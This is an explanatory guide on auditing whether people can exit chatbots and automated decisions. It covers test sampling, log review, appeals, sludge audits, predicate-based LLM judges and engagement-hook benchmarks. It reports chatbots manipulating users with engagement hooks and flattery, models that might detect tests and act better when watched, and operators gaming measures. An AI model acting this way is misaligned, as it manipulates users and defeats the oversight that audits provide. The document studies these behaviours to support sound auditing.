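For *p* = 0.09 and *n* = 200, the formula gives a range of about 6% to 14%. The whole range is above 5%, so the bank has breached the limit. An auditor can use the same formula to judge any other result from 200 tests.

| Unexplained refusals in 200 requests | Verdict on a 5% limit |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | Within the limit |
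| 4 to 16 | Unclear, so run more tests |
| 17 or more | Breach |

The middle range is wide. A bank with 8 refusals, or 4%, is probably within the limit, but an auditor needs a larger test to be confident of that.

The formula assumes that the 200 requests are independent, which they aren't if the testers repeat scripts. Suppose they used only 20 wordings, sent each one ten times, and got all 18 refusals from two of them. If each wording counts as one test, two out of 20 failed, and the interval runs from about 3% to 30%. That includes 5%, so the auditor can no longer conclude that the bank breached the limit. Repeating a script shows whether the chatbot treats the same words consistently, but testing 200 different wordings shows far more about how it treats customers.

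Even a test of 200 ways of asking for a person only measures how often the chatbot fails on the auditor's list, which may differ from how often it fails for customers. Failing on "agent", which thousands of people type, does more harm than failing on a phrase that hardly anyone uses. An auditor with access to the logs can weight each wording by how often customers use it.

### Comparing languages, ages and disabilities

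A good overall result can hide a group that has more trouble getting out. Suppose the chatbot recognises 95% of requests in English and 85% in Spanish, and a tenth of customers write in Spanish. The overall rate is 94%, but Spanish speakers are three times as likely to have a request missed.

To find such gaps, testers should send the same requests in each language at similar times. With 200 requests in each, a ten-point difference has a margin of error of about six points, so it is probably real. With 20 in each, the margin is about 18 points, so the test can't show whether a ten-point difference is real. An auditor limited to 400 tests should therefore compare two groups rather than ten.

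*Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that the British bank NatWest developed to sort reports of fraud, scams and disputed payments. Its filters block messages that aren't in English. The bank has a security reason for this, since its testers included non-English messages in their simulated attacks. But a customer who has just lost her savings may ask for help in Polish. An audit should check whether she then reaches a person or is only asked to write in English.

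Translated scripts won't reveal every barrier. The chat may time out on a customer who types slowly, and one who uses a screen reader may never find an unlabelled "person" button. On a phone line, speech software may not recognise the speech of someone with a stammer. Banks know their customers' ages but often not their disabilities, so logs alone can't show these gaps. The auditor should pay people with disabilities to run the tests with their usual equipment.

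### What to look for in the logs

The operator's log may list only the exit requests its system recognised, which makes it look as if the system missed none. To find missed requests, someone has to read conversations in which the system recognised no request.

Suppose a bank's chatbot correctly marked 600 of 5,000 conversations as containing an exit request. Reviewers read a random 200 of the remaining 4,400 and find eight more requests, such as "could somebody ring me?". That is 4%, which suggests about 176 missed requests in all. The chatbot therefore recognised about 600 out of 776, or 77%. Because this estimate rests on only eight missed requests, the true figure could be anywhere from 64% to 87%, which is still well short of 100%.

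The auditor can also use the logs to find customers who asked to leave the chatbot and then went silent. To learn why they went silent, the auditor needs the follow-up calls that the bank should already be making for its training data. The auditor also needs employees' records of transferred cases that the chatbot could have solved. If the audit didn't count these needless transfers, a bank that sent all its customers to the queue would get the best score.

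### Why successful appeals are a poor measure

When the exit is a review, the operator usually has a reversal rate, the share of appealed decisions that reviewers change. This rate may not reflect the system's overall accuracy, because it covers only decisions that people appealed.

Suppose a benefits agency refuses 100,000 claims. Only 1,000 people appeal, and reviewers reverse 600 of the refusals. A critic could cite the 60% of appealed refusals that were reversed, while the agency could cite the 0.6% of all refusals that it had to correct. Both figures are correct, but neither is the agency's error rate. The 30% reversal rate for moderation decisions in the EU isn't an error rate either.

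An auditor then checks a random sample of the 99,000 refusals that nobody appealed and finds that 10% are wrong.

| | Refusals | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed | 1,000 | 600 |
| Not appealed | 99,000 | 9,900 |
| Total | 100,000 | 10,500 |

The error rate is 10.5%, and appeals corrected 600 of the 10,500 errors, or about 6%. (This assumes that reviewers were right about the 400 refusals they upheld.)

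The check doesn't have to be large. Reviewing 400 files at half an hour each takes 200 hours. If the auditor finds 40 mistakes, the true error rate among people who didn't appeal is probably between 7% and 13%, which would mean appeals corrected between 4% and 8% of the errors. The reviewers need evidence beyond what the software used, or they will repeat its mistakes, as Michigan's staff did with averaged wages. The files should also include some approved claims, with the original decisions hidden, so that reviewers can't assume every file is a refusal.

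### Counting needless steps with a sludge audit

Test callers can show that an exit takes 24 minutes, but not how many of those minutes are necessary. Governments have a method for working this out, called a sludge audit. The idea goes back at least to Sunstein's *Sludge Audits* (2020), and the government of New South Wales, an Australian state, has its own version. NSW Government's *Sludge Academy paves the way to better government services* describes sludge as unnecessary friction that makes it harder for people to do what they want, and says it often has a greater effect on people who are stressed or disadvantaged.

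The auditor lists every step a person has to take, records how long each one lasts, and asks what would go wrong without it. For the bank's customer, the list might look like this:

| Step | Minutes | Is it needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the charge | 1 | Yes |
| Reads the transaction record three times | 3 | No, she has already seen the charge |
| Asks for a person | 1 | Yes |
| Passes an identity check | 1 | Yes |
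| Waits in a queue | 12 | Only if the bank can't call her back |
| Passes a second identity check | 2 | No, the first result could go with her |
| Explains the charge again | 4 | No, her messages could go with her |

Nine of the 24 minutes are clearly unnecessary, and a callback would free her from the 12-minute wait. If 150 customers go through this and their time is worth $20 an hour, the nine minutes cost them a total of $450, which doesn't appear in the bank's accounts.

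NSW Government's *Making government easier by eliminating 'sludge'* (2021) reports that changes by the state's planning department cut the time customers spent on one process by 73%, saving each customer time worth A$213 per order. This implies that each order took time worth about A$290 before the changes and about A$80 afterwards. These figures don't include stress or anything people lost by giving up.

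The method has spread, and *Fixing frictions* draws lessons from ten government case studies. The method works best when the auditor sees the process as customers do. The NSW Government's *The world’s first sludge-a-thon to eliminate sludge and improve customer experience* describes another New South Wales programme, in which teams used customer feedback as well as data to decide which steps to work on. A bank that listed the steps from its own flow chart might leave out the second identity check, because the chart shows one check in the chatbot and another in the call centre, and nobody at the bank goes through both.

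A sludge audit depends on judging which steps are necessary, and an operator can defend almost any step as a precaution against fraud. The auditor should ask for evidence, such as how many impostors a second identity check caught last year that the first had missed.

### Building an automated judge

People can read 200 test conversations in a few days, but not 200,000, so larger audits can use a language model as the judge. If an auditor only gives the model a transcript and asks whether the customer could get out, it has to decide what counts as a request, a handoff and a good reason all at once, and it may decide differently each time.

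Mazza and Levi split such judgements into narrow questions, which they call predicates, and use ordinary code to combine the answers. An intermediate version of their program for the escalation rule has two predicates. The first is whether the customer raised the same unresolved problem at least three times. The second is whether the agent's last reply connects the customer with a human, judged from that reply alone. The code marks the agent as correct if both answers are yes or both are no.

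For each model below, they ran the development process three times and tested the finished programs on 286 customer service conversations, about half of which the agent had handled correctly. The finished programs may use different predicates from these two. The scores are averages.

| Model that answers the questions | Whole policy in one question | Finished programs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 56% | 82% |
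| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69% | 95% |

With a single question, the smallest model did little better than a coin toss. Splitting the question improves on this, though a rival method that searches for a good sequence of model calls beat the finished programs with both GPT models, at 86% and 92%. Separate predicates also let an auditor replace one and keep the other. The predicate that counts to three needs replacing, because it would mark a chatbot as wrong for letting a customer leave at her first request. The handoff predicate is worth keeping, because it doesn't accept a phone number as a handoff.

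An auditor could combine the handoff predicate with two new ones, which ask whether the customer's message is an exit request and whether the reply states an accepted reason for keeping her. After an exit request, the code would sort replies like this:

| Chatbot's reply | Connects her with a human? | States an accepted reason? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm connecting you now." | Yes | Not needed | Released |
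| "I need to check who you are first, because the employee will see your account." | No | Yes | Explained hold |
| "You can call the number on the back of your card." | No | No | Unexplained hold |
| "I can help with card transactions!" | No | No | Unexplained hold |
| "A colleague will ring you at ten tomorrow." | Yes | Not needed | Released, if the call comes |

A statement that a human will contact the customer satisfies Mazza and Levi's predicate, but a judge can't tell from the transcript whether anybody did, as the last row shows. The auditor has to check the phone records or ask the tester.

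A judge should also give the same verdict each time it judges the same case. A bank facing a fine would have good reason to object if a third of the verdicts against it could change on a rerun. Mazza and Levi ran each system five times on another of their tasks. Two large reasoning models that judged the whole task at once changed their answers on 26% and 37% of the samples, while programs built from predicates changed theirs on 5% to 7%.

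### How a judge's mistakes affect the result

Even an accurate judge can report a breach by a bank that has kept within the limit. Suppose the bank's true rate of unexplained refusals is 4%, or eight in 200 conversations, and the judge catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 192. It will flag about 17 conversations, seven correctly and ten wrongly, which is enough for a breach. A person should therefore read every conversation the judge flags, plus a random sample of the rest to check for refusals it missed.

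The auditor should first have people label some conversations, then measure how often the automated judge agrees with them on each question. When Atreya and colleagues did this at NatWest with GPT-4.1 as the judge, it agreed with human experts 79% to 92% of the time on matters such as factual accuracy and compliance with the rules, but only about 60% of the time on empathy and whether a customer would be frustrated. Answering yes or no at random would produce 50% agreement. A judge like this can help decide whether a reply contained a handoff, but an auditor shouldn't rely on it to find customers who are about to give up.

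### What handoff precision and recall mean

Atreya and colleagues also report that NatWest's system scored over 90% on both recall and precision for its handoffs. Recall is the share of necessary handoffs that the system makes, so low recall means wrongful holds. Precision is the share of its handoffs that are necessary, so low precision means needless releases. If 150 customers need a person and both measures are exactly 90%, the system hands over 135 of them and holds 15. It also hands over 15 customers who don't need a person.

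These are good results, and few operators publish both figures. But they depend on what counts as a necessary handoff and what counts as making one. The bank tested the system with trigger phrases for situations such as a customer wanting to end the chat or showing signs of vulnerability. A system can do well on these phrases and still miss "this is useless" if nobody included that phrase. The researchers based their simulated customers on transcripts of real phone calls, which helps, but people may ask for a human differently when they type.

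A NatWest handoff can also mean guiding the customer to a specialist team's direct phone line. A reply that only gave the customer the number would fail Mazza and Levi's predicate, so the same conversation could count as a success in one study and a failure in the other. A direct line to fraud specialists is more useful than a general switchboard. An auditor can resolve the disagreement by having testers call the number and adding the wait to their minutes to exit.

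### Checking whether a model tries to keep people talking

The most direct way to audit companion chatbots and assistants is to send hundreds of goodbyes and read the replies, as De Freitas and colleagues did. Benchmarks cover a wider range of conversations but provide less information about exits.

DarkBench (2025), an early audit, found manipulative patterns in about half of its conversations with 14 models, according to *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026). Its prompts were synthetic, and the models it tested are now old.

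In *Eudaimonia*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prepared 969 opening messages from messages that real people had sent to ChatGPT. They used 322 unchanged and had language models rewrite others to make bad behaviour more likely. They then tested whether each model's reply broke any of nine requirements, such as not flattering the user and not claiming human experiences. Another requirement prohibits engagement hooks, tactics that prolong a conversation or encourage a return visit beyond what the user asked for.

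The benchmark now covers 26 models, including four from September 2026. The table gives the share of checks that some of these models failed across all nine requirements. The last column comes from 229 longer conversations, in which one bad reply fails a check, so its failure rates tend to be higher.

| Model | Opening messages | Longer conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.7 | 13.8% | 20.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% | 24.0% |
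| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.6% | 42.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.8% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 33.6% | 47.3% |
| Grok-3 | 67.3% | Not tested |

These rates are useful for comparing models, but they don't show how often the models misbehave in everyday use, because Huang and colleagues chose messages that had already led at least one older model to break the requirement being tested. The rates also show that a company can improve quickly. Grok-4.7, the best of the 26 models, came out 19 months after Grok-3, the worst.

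Of the benchmark's requirements, only the one on engagement hooks bears on exits. Claude Opus 4.6, the main judge, found hooks in 49.3% of the replies it checked for them. Among the 22 models tested by May 2026, GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate. But the figures for hooks are among the least reliable in the benchmark. GPT-5.4, judging the same replies, found hooks in 79.3% of them. People agreed with Claude's verdicts on hooks 82.5% of the time and with GPT-5.4's only 57.5% of the time, so the lower figure is more believable. Slightly rewording the user's message changed the verdict in 14 of 36 comparisons.

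Part of the difficulty is that the definition is broad. It covers cliffhangers and guilt, which make it harder to leave, but also "feel free to reach out anytime", which mostly doesn't. An auditor who wants to know whether people can end a conversation should ask a narrower question, such as whether the reply to a goodbye requests another message or withholds something the user might want.

The longer conversations show that an audit shouldn't stop at the first reply. Huang and colleagues selected conversations in which ChatGPT broke a requirement in a later reply but not in the first. Of the 273 failures they confirmed in these conversations, 126 were engagement hooks. A model may behave well at first and start using hooks later, when the user is more likely to want to leave.

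Auditors can't rely on complaints to reveal this kind of manipulation, because people rarely notice it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 participants plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics such as flattery and favouring certain brands. Participants could flag suspicious replies, but 80% didn't flag a single manipulative one. Similarly, a user who stays for another half hour because of a teaser may think she simply enjoyed the chat. Complaints may be a better guide to blocked handoffs, because someone who has asked for a person three times knows she is stuck.

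### How operators can game the measures

Once a measure affects a manager's bonus or a regulator's decision, people will find ways to improve the number without making it easier for people to get out. The best protection is to pair each measure with another that gets worse when this happens.

| Measure | How to improve it without helping anyone | What to measure as well |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to a person | Transfer customers to staff who can't do anything | Minutes until someone acts on the case |
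| Share of people let out | Close the case when the chat ends | Cases still open a week later |
| Unexplained holds | Give an identity check as the reason for every delay | Whether the reason fits the case |
| Requests recognised | Classify vague requests as something else | Requests that outside reviewers find |
| Wrongful holds | Send everyone to an employee | Needless releases and waiting times |

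The easiest way to game a time limit is to transfer customers quickly to staff who have no power to help. A bank could meet AB 1609's 15-minute limit by connecting the customer within four minutes to someone who can only read the transaction record aloud. Testers should therefore ask the employee for something specific, such as opening a dispute, and keep timing until someone does it. If the median is four minutes to reach a person and 31 minutes to open a dispute, the auditor should publish both figures.

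An exit that closes the case is harder to spot because the customer does get out. When she ends the chat, the software marks the dispute as resolved, and the bank records a successful exit with no wait. A week later the $150 is still on her statement. Testers should log back in after a week to see whether their cases are still open, and the auditor should count how many real customers had to start again with the same problem.

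Operators can also train a model on a known test. Huang and colleagues published their opening messages in May 2026, so a developer could have taught a later model to answer them well. They kept the longer conversations secret, and the two models that did best on the public messages also did best in the secret conversations, which suggests their improvement was real. Exit auditors can likewise publish their method, definitions and results but keep most of their wordings secret and replace them each time.

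Keeping a test secret doesn't help if the model can detect it from the conversation. The model might detect stilted phrasing, or an account with no past transactions, and let a tester exit the loop more readily than a customer. An operator could also arrange this deliberately with a list of test accounts.

Making tests realistic is harder than it seems. Huang and colleagues showed seven people pairs of messages, one real and one rewritten, and asked which was real. The participants were right only 29% of the time, which the researchers take as evidence that nobody can tell the two apart. But guessing would give about 50%. The lower score suggests that the rewritten messages differed in some way that made them seem more human, which a model might also detect.

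The auditor should therefore compare the tests with what happens to real customers. If the chatbot recognises 95% of the testers' requests but only 77% of those that reviewers find in the logs, the model may be detecting the tests, or the scripts may be clearer than the way customers write. To find out which, the auditor can take real requests from the logs, remove personal details, and have testers send them again word for word. If the chatbot recognises requests from testers that it missed from customers, and nobody has updated it in the meantime, the wording can't be the reason.
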